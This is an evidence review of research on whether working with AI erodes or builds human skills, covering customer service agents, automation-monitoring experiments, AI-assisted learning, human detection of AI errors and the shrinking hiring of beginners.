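*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, is the best-known study of AI in this kind of work. It covers 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small businesses' technical questions by chat for a large US software company. The AI, built on the language model GPT-3, suggested replies and linked to relevant documentation. Agents could use, edit or ignore its suggestions.

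The company introduced the tool gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, partly because only two people were available to train agents to use it. The researchers could therefore compare the 1,636 agents who got it with those who got it later or never. Access raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour, initially about two on average, by 15%. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth did not improve significantly and resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats. Agents with less than a month in the job gained most, and those with more than a year gained nothing. New agents with the tool performed as well after two months as agents without it after more than six.

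These gains could hide a loss of skill if agents were just relying on the tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this using software outages, which cut off the suggestions for anything from a few minutes to a few hours. During outages, agents' chats were about 15% to 25% shorter than before they first got the AI, whereas dependence on it should have made them longer. Agents were barely faster during an outage one month after adoption, but clearly faster after three months. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start and not among those who had often ignored them, as one would expect if people were learning from the suggestions.

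This is some of the most direct evidence that using AI can improve unassisted performance, but the measure is rough. The researchers had no record of whether each chat resolved the customer's problem, so they could measure only its length, and an agent who had become careless might also finish sooner. Outages were rare, which makes the estimates noisy. Chat times fell more during outages than when the AI was working (10% to 15%), which is odd if the suggestions themselves save time. Perhaps customers brought easier problems during those hours. Agents who followed the advice closely may also have already been keener to learn.

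A later experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba found a similar split between strong and weak agents. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, randomly gave some agents an AI that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Weaker agents improved most. Among the top fifth of agents, customer ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem. These top agents used the AI less than others, but those who used it spent more time away in other chats and replied more slowly. That looks more like disruption than lost skill, although the trial did not test these agents with the AI switched off.

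### Suggestions leave the practice in place

The agents in the outage study kept doing the work themselves. The company assigned chats to whoever was free, so the AI did not change which problems each agent saw. Agents adopted only 38% of its suggestions on average, and for many messages it offered none. They also got more practice, handling about 2.8 chats an hour instead of 2.4. The AI showed them examples modelled on the best agents' replies, and they saw how each customer reacted.

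Caosun and Aral's model assumes that using AI always reduces skill on balance, but the outage result suggests this is wrong for this kind of tool. The version of Huang and Vishnoi's model in which people learn from the AI's output fits better. Suggestions may also help people handle a wider range of work. Chats became 15% shorter on the topics an agent had seen least, compared with 10% on those the agent knew best. Nobody checked whether agents could still handle those unfamiliar topics during an outage.

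An agent whose calls go to a bot gets none of this, because the agent has no customer to respond to and no suggestion to compare with their own idea. The outage study is therefore good evidence that working alongside AI doesn't necessarily erode skill, but it doesn't show what happens when routing takes away a whole kind of work.

### When the AI takes the chat

A different trial at Alibaba comes closer to that case. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. An AI system began handling standard chats on its own for 302 randomly chosen workers, who supervised it and could take over. These workers still handled all non-standard chats, and the other 345 handled every chat themselves.

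The table compares the AI's chats with similar ones that the second group handled from start to finish. Ratings are out of five.

| How the AI's chat went | Share of chats | Length | Customers who came back within a week | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged a problem beyond the AI | 44% | +19% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 9% | +41% | +6 points | −0.93 |
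| Worker stepped in first | 12% | +10% | −3 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| AI finished alone | 35% | −65% | No clear change | −0.86 |

When the AI reached its limits on a technical problem, the workers who took over did about as well as if they had handled the chat from the start. They did much worse with customers who were already frustrated, and they put less effort into those chats, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers thought it was too late to help these customers by the time they took over. An earlier warning might help with that, but it's not clear that more practice would.

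The successful rescues are weak evidence about overseers who have stopped doing the work, because all these workers had handled standard chats themselves until the trial began, and the AI hardly reduced their practice. It started about 37 chats per supervising worker over 17 days, and the worker took over 24 of them. On average, each worker lost 13 complete chats, or less than one of roughly 34 a day.

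The workers' remaining chats improved slightly, with ratings rising by 0.09 points and chats becoming 1.8% shorter. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to attention, because workers were switching away from these chats less often. *Automation Enables Specialization* reports a related effect in a field experiment with supermarket cashiers, who normally both scan goods and take payment. It attributes the effect to people putting more effort into the work that automation leaves them. Such gains can appear within days, before anyone has had time to become more skilled, so a manager should not take them as a sign that narrower work is building expertise.

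Wang and colleagues also consider making some workers full-time supervisors of the AI. These supervisors might notice a customer's frustration sooner, but they could gradually lose their knowledge of customers' problems and their skill at solving them. The 17-day trial did not measure this and would have been too short to show it.

### Narrow work wins the day, varied work wins the year

Field studies from before today's AI tools give a better idea of what happens over months. *Specialization and Variety in Repetitive Tasks* (Staats and Gino, 2012) used two and a half years of records from a Japanese bank, covering 111 workers and almost 600,000 tasks. Processing a home loan involved 17 kinds of task, such as entering data from an application or requesting a credit report, and an average task took under three minutes. Software assigned the work, and it tended to keep people on the task they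 had done last and move them when a backlog built up elsewhere. The study found no sign that some workers persistently got more variety than others, so the results are unlikely to reflect managers giving varied work to their best people.

Within a day, specialising made workers faster. Staats and Gino calculated from their statistical model that a worker would do the hundredth task of the day 3.7% faster than average after doing the same task all day, and 2.3% faster after dividing the day equally among four tasks. Over 10,000 tasks, or 100 days at that pace, the worker with varied tasks would be 23% faster than the specialist. Workers gained more from experience of their current task if they had also done others, and they got better at switching. Staats and Gino recommend giving people one task for the whole day and changing it from day to day, but did not test this schedule.

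Research on software maintenance gives more reason for caution about variety. *A Matter of Balance* (Narayanan, Balasubramanian and Swaminathan, 2009) analysed 5,711 maintenance tasks by 88 people at an offshore support company. Specialisation made them more productive. Variety also helped, but too much could impede learning. Staats and Gino report that fixing a software fault took two and a half days on average, so switching to an unfamiliar part of the software probably slows people down much more than switching between two data-entry forms.

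These results are a problem for routing by past success, even if a company cares only about output. Specialists will look better in a record that covers a few days, because their advantage shows up at once, while the benefit of variety takes months to appear.

The studies are less useful for understanding oversight than the 23% suggests. Staats and Gino measured speed, because the bank's error rates were low and hardly varied. Variety may have helped partly by keeping workers interested, since those with a lot of experience at one task eventually slowed down. The bank's tasks were also closely related steps in processing the same kind of loan. A claims handler who decides liability claims all year might learn much less about motor claims.

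### Turnover and a shrinking workforce

Call center agents rarely stay long enough for their skills to fade over many years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% leave each year. At that rate, only 16% of new agents would remain after two years, so how well newcomers learn matters more than skill loss among veterans. If a bot takes the simple contacts, beginners have to start on harder ones.

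AI suggestions may keep beginners in the job. Agents with less than six months' experience were about 10 percentage points less likely to leave if they had the AI, compared with a usual rate of 25%. Managers may have given the tool to people they expected to stay, which would exaggerate the effect. There is no comparable evidence for bots that take the easy calls. Outsource Accelerator, a trade publication, reports a survey in which 84% of customer service leaders were changing the skills or experience they require of new agents, and half had paused hiring or planned to. These employers' plans do not show whether new agents learn more slowly.

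Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) puts worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after no such declines from 2009 until then. The decline began in high-income countries. Of the workers in middle-income countries who move to other jobs, only 10.8% reach better-paid fields such as technical support or software, and half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

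The decline coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but that doesn't prove they caused it. It is also uneven, as Rogelberg reports in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* that overseas call center employment is still growing fast. Even if AI caused the whole decline, bots may not be taking calls away from agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that an AI that only made suggestions could let the company they studied handle the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work. If the company cut jobs as a result, the remaining agents would see the same mix of problems as before.

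### The missing test

Nobody appears to have measured how well agents handle a type of contact without AI after a bot has handled it for a year. The evidence that people keep or improve their skills comes from workers who kept seeing all or nearly all of the range of problems. This gives some reason to expect that AI suggestions will preserve the breadth of workers' skills, but almost no reason to expect that routing will.

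Call centers could run this test more easily than hospitals, because a badly handled refund does much less harm than a missed cancer. In August 2024, Alibaba had most of what the test required. It had labelled every chat as suitable for the AI or not, including those that went to people, and had randomly chosen which workers would hand chats over to the AI. On 1 September it gave the AI to all workers, which left no comparison group.

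## Does doing a task make people better at catching errors in it?

A call center might test its agents and find that they can no longer handle refunds alone. That result would not show whether they would miss the bot's mistakes on refunds, because checking a task might take less skill than doing it. If people can check work just as well without practising the task themselves, an employer has little reason to keep them practising for the sake of oversight.

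### Steering and watching

Psychologists first studied this with people who either steered something or watched an autopilot steer it. Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection*, describe an experiment by Young in which watchers took two to five times as long to notice a change in the system as the people controlling it. Overseers usually aren't controlling the system when something goes wrong, so it is more useful to compare watchers who have done the task before with watchers who have not.

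Kessel and Wickens made that comparison soon afterwards in *The Internal Model*. Eighteen students either steered a cursor with a joystick to follow a moving target or watched an autopilot do it. About five times in each 150-second trial, the cursor began to respond as if it had become heavier, and the students had to press a trigger when they noticed. One group steered for three days and then watched for three. Another watched first and then steered, and a third only watched.

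Students who were steering noticed the changes faster and more accurately than those who were watching. When the students who had steered switched to watching, they did better than students who were watching for the first time. Familiarity with the experiment doesn't explain this, because the group that only watched got no better in its second three days. Students who had watched first gained at most a small advantage when they began to steer, and it was gone by the next day of testing.

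This is the most direct evidence that practising a task makes someone better at overseeing it, but it is limited. Each group had only six students, and the key difference was barely statistically significant. The five people in the 1977 experiment had practised both steering and watching, but were no better at watching than students in the later experiment who had never steered.

Kessel and Wickens thought that steering helped partly because people could feel the change through the joystick. That benefit would mean little for a contract lawyer. But students also did better after they had let go of the joystick, probably because they had learned how the system normally behaved.

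Ephrath and Curry got the opposite result in 1977 when 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft with no view of the runway. Gawron (2019) reports in *Is Something Wrong?* that pilots took longer to detect failures in whichever direction they were steering by hand, and missed failures only in that direction. Steering had kept them busy, and the failures pushed the aircraft off its path, which a pilot who was only watching could see. In Kessel and Wickens's experiment, the failures instead changed how the system responded to control. Rouse later suggested that controlling a system helps people detect failures only if it gives them useful cues and leaves them enough attention to use those cues.

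The two results conflict about what a person should be doing when a failure happens, but not about past practice, because all of Ephrath and Curry's pilots could already fly. Together, they suggest that a good overseer may be someone who has done the task often but does not have to do it while checking.

### Ten minutes back on the task

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested whether briefly returning an automated task to people would make them better at monitoring the automation. People in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system handled the engine task. For the first 40 minutes, all groups were poor at noticing when that system failed. One group then took over the engine task for ten minutes, another did so only if they had been monitoring badly, and a comparison group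 never did. Once the automation had the task again, the first two groups noticed significantly more of its failures than before.

Ten minutes back on the engine task probably restored attention more than skill, because these people had been away from it for well under an hour and skills usually last much longer than that. They may also have learned something new about what a failure looked like. In either case, the result is weak evidence about a lawyer who has not drafted a contract for five years. An afternoon of drafting might remind the lawyer to read more carefully, but it would not bring back years of knowledge about what contracts should contain.

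A more recent experiment also found an effect that has little to do with lost skill. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, trained 204 students to keep simulated aircraft apart. Half then used automation that resolved conflicts by itself. The other half used automation that only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, so they still had to judge which pairs would come too close and move them. Both systems missed the same six of 30 conflicts.

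Students with the more automated system resolved about as many of the conflicts it had missed as the other group did, but took 12.1 seconds longer. Everyone had received the same manual training that day, so the delay reflects how closely they were following the traffic. Students in both groups were also less likely to resolve a missed conflict when their workload felt heavier than usual. A 12-second delay matters in air traffic control, but it would hardly matter in legal work.

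Partial involvement may also affect how people work afterwards. Gawron describes an experiment in which 30 maritime students diagnosed faults on a simulated ship. Some entered values into a support system, while others received the diagnosis automatically. Both groups received the same advice, but students with the automatic system took more wrong actions. When the researchers removed both systems, the students who had entered values solved problems in a more structured way.

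### Programmers who learned with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a Python library none of them had used. The programmers had 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as they could. Half could use a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which could write correct code for both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

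Programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for the others, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship program supported the work. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, which tested whether people could find and diagnose errors in code, and smallest on questions about what a piece of code does. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison between question types, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result. A plausible explanation is that both groups read code during the tasks, but the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

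What people learned also varied with how they used the AI.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
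| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The programmers who relied on the AI to deal with their errors scored lowest, which fits the explanation for the debugging gap. But these groups are tiny and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have both asked better questions and learned more.

The experiment is about never-skilling, which means failing to acquire a skill in the first place. Most participants had coded for years, and they failed to learn something new over half an hour. The experiment does not show that experienced programmers lose the ability to debug code they already understand. The quiz also did not test how well people supervise an AI, so the lower scores are not direct evidence that they would miss more AI errors.

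### Who catches an AI's mistakes

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on that step in *Looks Fine to Me*. They had 36 programmers oversee a coding agent on six short tasks each. On two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden fault that the automatic checks missed. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

The programmers fixed 28 of 71 hidden faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Knowing how to program helped, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. However, the programmers rated their own level, and only six were beginners and only seven were advanced.

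The study also recorded how people missed the other 43 faults.

| What the programmer did | Faults missed |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example provided | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there | 5 |
| Got a result that exposed the fault but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but did not fix it | 4 |

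In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the example would not necessarily reveal this. A programmer could expose the fault by entering a charge and an equal refund and checking that the balance was zero, but only if they thought refunds might go wrong. The 23 general checks are hard to classify because some programmers may not have known what else to test, while others may not have cared enough to try. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and did not seem to need as much effort.

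Programmers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had missed a fault. In 34 of the 43 cases, the programmer who had missed the fault rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. This is a reason for caution about a survey in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026), which found that people were less confident that they could prove an answer correct when the problem was harder. The survey was given to students and staff at a German university three times over six months. It had only 21 to 36 respondents each time and no comparison group, so it cannot show whether anyone's ability to check had changed.

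Experienced doctors generally resist wrong advice from AI better than beginners. Sánchez reports figures from an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans an AI had wrongly flagged. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as normal without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal either way.

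People can resist bad advice without ignoring good advice. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, wrong advice on ear infections misled every group on balance except doctors with more than ten years' experience. These doctors were also less likely than medical students to stick with a wrong diagnosis when the advice was right. In the chest X-ray experiment, years of experience did not predict which radiologists did worse with AI. This may be because that experiment measured the overall effect of AI, and experience matters mainly when the AI is wrong.

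Experts still miss many errors. In *EduPanel (2026)*, experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos, and researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught 29% of these errors when the rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. Even when they disagreed with the AI's rating, they often left their own unchanged.

Skill probably helps in part because people often check a task by doing it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI (2025)* describes workshops in which people were supposed to oversee an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by grading the tests themselves and comparing the results. Someone who checks this way can catch an error only if they would not make the same one.

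All these comparisons are between different people, though. Experienced radiologists have done more readings, but they may also be more confident or talented than those who left the profession. The experiments show that overseers with more experience tend to catch more errors, but not that an experienced overseer who stops practising will perform like a beginner again.

### A firm that did not notice its loss

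An accounting firm offers a rare example of what happens when experienced people stop doing a task for years. Rinta-Kahila, whose team published the case in 2023, describes it in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* The firm had used rule-based software, not AI, to track the depreciation of clients' assets and produce reports for tax and other purposes. When it stopped using the software, its accountants could no longer do the work properly. The firm discovered this only after a client found errors in reports the accountants had prepared by hand. It had to pay the software's supplier to correct the errors, and the accountants had to relearn the work.

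While the software was running, the accountants lost track of what it was doing. The supplier kept up with changes in tax law, so they had little reason to. They also stopped checking the reports, which were almost always right. Since they neither did the task nor checked it, their daily work could not have shown them what they had forgotten.

The case is good evidence that a firm can lose a skill without noticing. It is weaker evidence about oversight, because the errors were in the accountants' own reports and the software had worked almost flawlessly. The accounting manager still thought the software was highly beneficial. If the firm had kept it, the lost skill might never have caused a problem.

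### Why skilled people miss rare errors

Reliable software creates another difficulty because its errors are rare, and people are worse at finding things they rarely see. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 in a single session. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers in ordinary work, where cancer is rare, than in that session. They had not lost their skill, because they found more of the cancers when they expected cancer to be more common.

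*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images, 16% when they appeared in a tenth, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. Cancers are even rarer in screening, at three or four per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

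*Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* sets out the leading explanation, which is that people stop searching sooner when targets are rare and report that nothing is there before they have looked where the target is. Another possibility is that people get so used to answering "no" that they sometimes do it by reflex. This differs from the problem Bainbridge described, in which people fail to keep watching a screen for a brief signal, because a mammogram or a draft contract stays on the screen for as long as the reader wants.

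These findings suggest that as AI improves, reviewers will miss a larger share of its remaining errors. Suppose a lawyer reviews 1,000 contract drafts and misses errors at the same rates as people in the laboratory. If the AI makes an error in 10% of the drafts, the lawyer misses 16 of the 100 errors. If it makes an error in only 1%, the lawyer misses 3 of 10. The client is still better off with the improved AI, because fewer bad contracts get through. Nobody has shown that the laboratory rates apply to contracts, which take much longer to read than a simple image.

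The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempted remedies, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that helped was mixing in short periods when targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, but it also led to more false alarms.

### Telling the causes apart

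An insurer whose handlers miss the AI's errors could find out why by testing them on claims that the AI got wrong. Each handler would decide some of these claims alone and others with the AI's answer in view. The insurer would also vary how often the AI was wrong. Suppose three handlers caught the following shares of the errors:

| Handler | Without AI | AI wrong half the time | AI wrong 1% of the time | Main problem |
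|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 45% | 42% | 40% | Lost skill |
| Beth | 85% | 45% | 40% | Automation bias |
| Carla | 85% | 80% | 50% | Rare errors |

In ordinary work, where the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the three look much alike, but they need different help. Amir needs to practise deciding motor claims. Beth knows how to decide them and might do better if she had to give her own answer before seeing the AI's. Carla rejects the AI's wrong answers when she expects them, so more practice would probably do little for her. She may need to see errors more often, perhaps by having the insurer plant some, or to have a second check on her work.

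Real handlers may have more than one of these problems, and lost skill can itself lead people to stop checking. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who decides how hard to check an AI's output. Checking costs effort, and it pays off only if the worker finds an error and can correct it. With the paper's illustrative values and a worker of average speed, the benefit of checking is

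2.8 × (share of errors caught) − effort,

where effort runs from 0 to 1. A worker who could catch half of the AI's errors at full effort does best by making about two-thirds of that effort, which catches 40%. One who could catch only a quarter at full effort does best by not checking at all. A small loss of skill near that threshold can therefore stop someone from checking, even if they are not lazy and do not trust the AI too much. A manager who saw Amir approving claims unread might think he was careless, when he had stopped reading them because he could no longer tell which ones were wrong.

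## Are fewer people learning the skills that oversight needs?

Amir could decide motor claims before the AI took them over, so practice might restore his skill. Someone who joins the insurer after that has no such skill to restore. Even if the insurer keeps all its present handlers in practice, it could run out of competent reviewers when they retire.

Beginners are especially exposed because organisations tend to give them the same kind of work that they first give to AI. A junior lawyer gets the standard lease before the complicated merger because the lease is simple and a partner can check it in minutes, which are also good reasons to give it to an AI. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) suggests that AI may be taking over the routine, easily checked work that used to give employers a reason to hire beginners.

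The supply of future overseers depends on how many people enter a line of work and how many of them become good at it. AI could reduce either number, or increase the second.

### Surgeons who no longer needed a trainee

One of the best-documented cases of technology pushing beginners out of the work involves surgical robots, which surgeons control by hand rather than with AI. Open surgery usually takes four hands, so the surgeon needs the trainee's help. A surgical robot has four arms, and one surgeon can control them all from a console.

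Matt Beane spent two years comparing robotic and open surgery at five sites and studied how surgeons learn at 13 leading US teaching hospitals. He reported in *Shadow Learning* (2018) that the usual way of learning, by taking on more and more of an operation, worked well in open surgery but failed in robotic surgery, where trainees cleared away smoke and fluids or watched from a second console. When they operated, the senior surgeon kept correcting them and taking back control. According to *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (Masuda, 2020), Beane said they got "ten to twenty times less practice".

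Only a minority of the robotic trainees became competent, and they did so by bending the rules. They specialised in robotics at the expense of general training, practised with simulators and online videos, and operated near the limit of their ability with little supervision. Beane linked these habits to overspecialised surgeons and a supply of experts that was shrinking relative to demand.

Hospitals lost this training without anyone deciding to train fewer surgeons. It had taken little extra effort because each operation needed a second pair of hands, and it disappeared when that need did. A law firm that no longer needs people to write first drafts could lose its training in the same way. Its juniors would be like the trainee at the second console, who sees a lot of good work but makes few of the decisions.

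The comparison with open surgery makes it unlikely that these trainees were just less able or less keen. But observation and interviews cannot measure exactly how much skill they lacked, and the figure of ten to twenty is rough. A senior surgeon can hand over the controls at any time, so hospitals could restore much of the trainees' lost practice if they accepted slower operations.

### Practising with AI, then working without it

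Experiments can test more directly whether AI stops people from learning. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave high school students AI while they practised mathematics and then took it away. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes at a Turkish school had four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher explained a topic, the students practised, and then they took a test without books or laptops. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, some had an ordinary chat assistant built on GPT-4, and some had a version that gave hints instead of answers.

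| Help during practice | Practice grades compared with books only | Test grades compared with books only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | +48% | −17% |
| Assistant that gave hints | +127% | No significant difference |

Most students with the ordinary assistant just asked it for the answer, and they thought they had learned as much as everyone else. Students given hints overestimated how well they had done on the test.

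The two assistants differed in accuracy as well as in their willingness to give answers. The first was right only 51% of the time, whereas teachers had supplied the second with correct solutions. Some students may therefore have done badly because they copied wrong methods, which would be mis-skilling. If so, a more accurate AI would have done less damage.

A later set of experiments used an AI that did have the correct answers, and people still did worse afterwards. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 American adults for three online experiments of about 15 minutes each. Half or slightly more of the participants could ask GPT-5 for help with a series of problems. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone.

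| Task | People analysed | Solved alone: no AI earlier | Solved alone: AI earlier | Skipped: no AI → AI earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 74% | 57% | 11% → 20% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 77% | 71% | 7% → 10% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 89% | 76% | 1% → 8% |

The harm is probably smaller than the first result suggests. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but someone weak at fractions could pass that filter by copying from the AI. The second experiment screened people with a test beforehand, and the gap was 6 points rather than 17.

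Some of the gap may also reflect effort. If people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain about half of the difference in each experiment. Giving up did not reduce their pay, which did not depend on correct answers. They could also already do simple fractions, and nobody tested them again the next day. The experiments show that using AI briefly can make people do worse immediately afterwards, but they do not show that people never acquire a skill.

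In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who said they had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. People who had the AI but said they never used it solved 89%, 12 points more than the group without AI, although neither group had help while practising. So people who chose different ways of using the AI probably differed in other ways too. The school experiment is better evidence that hints are harmless, since the researchers decided who got them. Shen and Tamkin's programmers, who also chose how to use their AI, showed a similar split between those who asked for code and those who asked for explanations.

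### Lawyers and programmers over longer periods

A three-month trial with patent lawyers is closer to the contract lawyer's situation. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes the trial, run by Autor and colleagues, in which AI improved the lawyers' drafting while they used it. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did well and more did badly. AI may have sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others, in which case the average would hide both effects.

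Yao's own study follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Because the site does not record who uses AI, Yao looked for habits that AI use would probably produce: solving more problems at the first attempt, needing fewer attempts, and making fewer quick corrections after a failure. After ChatGPT came out, users whose habits were one standard deviation closer to this pattern gained about 18 fewer rating points. The average gain was about 300.

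Yao found no clear link of this kind among users who had also reached the finals of two contests that ban AI, one for university teams and one for school students. In the university contest, among people who had begun competing since mid-2021, a one standard deviation larger shift towards the pattern was associated with 0.16 more problems solved, against an average of 4.8. Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds eliminate people who let AI do their practice and leave those who use it to practise better.

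That may be right, but AI might not have caused the pattern. Users' habits did not change abruptly when ChatGPT appeared, and newer users did better on first attempts except on the easiest problems, where AI would help most. The result from the university contest rests on only 67 people who began in the AI era. Ratings are also relative, so they would not fall if everybody learned less. The study gives some reason to doubt that AI harms all learners equally, but it cannot show whether programmers as a group are learning less than they used to.

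### Fewer young people in the jobs AI can do

If employers hired fewer beginners, there would be fewer future experts, even if AI didn't affect how people learn. In August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employers in the United States seemed to be hiring fewer beginners, and they have since extended their data to June 2026. They use records from ADP, a large payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers each month, and rank occupations by how much of the work AI could do.

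Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. The number in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. About half of that gap comes from growth in the other occupations, so it does not mean that 19% of the exposed jobs disappeared. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment has grown.

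The gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they lost more of them. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. In occupations where people use it mainly to support their own work, employment has held steady or risen.

Critics have offered many other causes. Fortune (2026) lists interest rates, which Google economists blamed, as well as overhiring by technology firms, remote work and the pandemic. A paper from the Economic Innovation Group (2026), a think tank, calls the AI diagnosis flawed. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed jobs. This is a good argument against blaming AI for the weak job market in general, but it is less effective against the payroll study, which compares young people in exposed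 jobs with young people in other jobs. A general slump should affect both groups.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Bottom Rung* cites a study by Bick and colleagues, which found that firms' adoption of AI had not reduced employment in the United States or Europe. The payroll data also show no overall loss of jobs. The Dallas Fed's *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026) likewise found a link between exposure and falling employment only among younger workers.

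Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the gap when they leave out technology firms or account for interest rates and remote work, and it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But they do not claim to have shown that AI caused it. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, the gap is smaller in national surveys, and it shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires. That last result is hard to interpret because AI may be best at the knowledge people get from formal education. The evidence that young workers in exposed jobs have fallen behind is fairly strong, but how much of this AI caused is much less certain.

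### Fewer jobs and less learning in each job

Payroll records count employees but don't show what they learn. If an insurer hires 20 trainees a year and half of them become good enough to review motor claims, its payroll records would still show 20 trainees.

| What changes | Trainees | Share who become competent | New reviewers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Fewer jobs | 16 | 50% | 8 |
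| Less learning | 20 | 25% | 5 |
| Both | 16 | 25% | 4 |
| Fewer jobs, better training | 16 | 62.5% | 10 |

Employment statistics would pick up the case in the second row but not the worse case in the third, where the insurer has as many trainees as ever. Similarly, the fall in call center employment doesn't measure what the remaining agents learn.

Eight new reviewers might also be enough. If AI decides most claims and seldom makes mistakes, the insurer may need fewer people to check them. A smaller intake is a problem only if intake falls faster than the need for skilled reviewers, and the payroll data do not measure that need. If a reviewer needs ten years of experience, any shortage caused by a smaller intake in 2023 would first appear in 2033, and the insurer could not fix it quickly.

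### Who pays for the beginner

Firms that will need experienced reviewers may not want to pay to train them, for a reason the economist Gary Becker explained in 1962. *Managing the Human Fallback* sets out his argument about general training, which is training that is equally useful to other employers. Once trained, a worker can leave for any firm that will pay what the new skill is worth. The firm that did the training must match that wage to keep the worker, so it never earns back the cost. In a competitive market, trainees therefore pay for general training themselves, usually by accepting lower wages while they learn.

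Firms could afford to train juniors because the juniors' routine work covered the cost. Suppose a junior lawyer's drafts are worth $60,000 a year to a firm and supervision costs $20,000. The firm can pay the junior $40,000 and break even. If an AI can produce the same drafts for $10,000, they are worth only that much to the firm, and the junior would have to pay the firm $10,000 a year for it to break even. The training might still raise the junior's later earnings by many times that amount, but few graduates could afford to pay, and minimum wage laws would generally forbid the arrangement.

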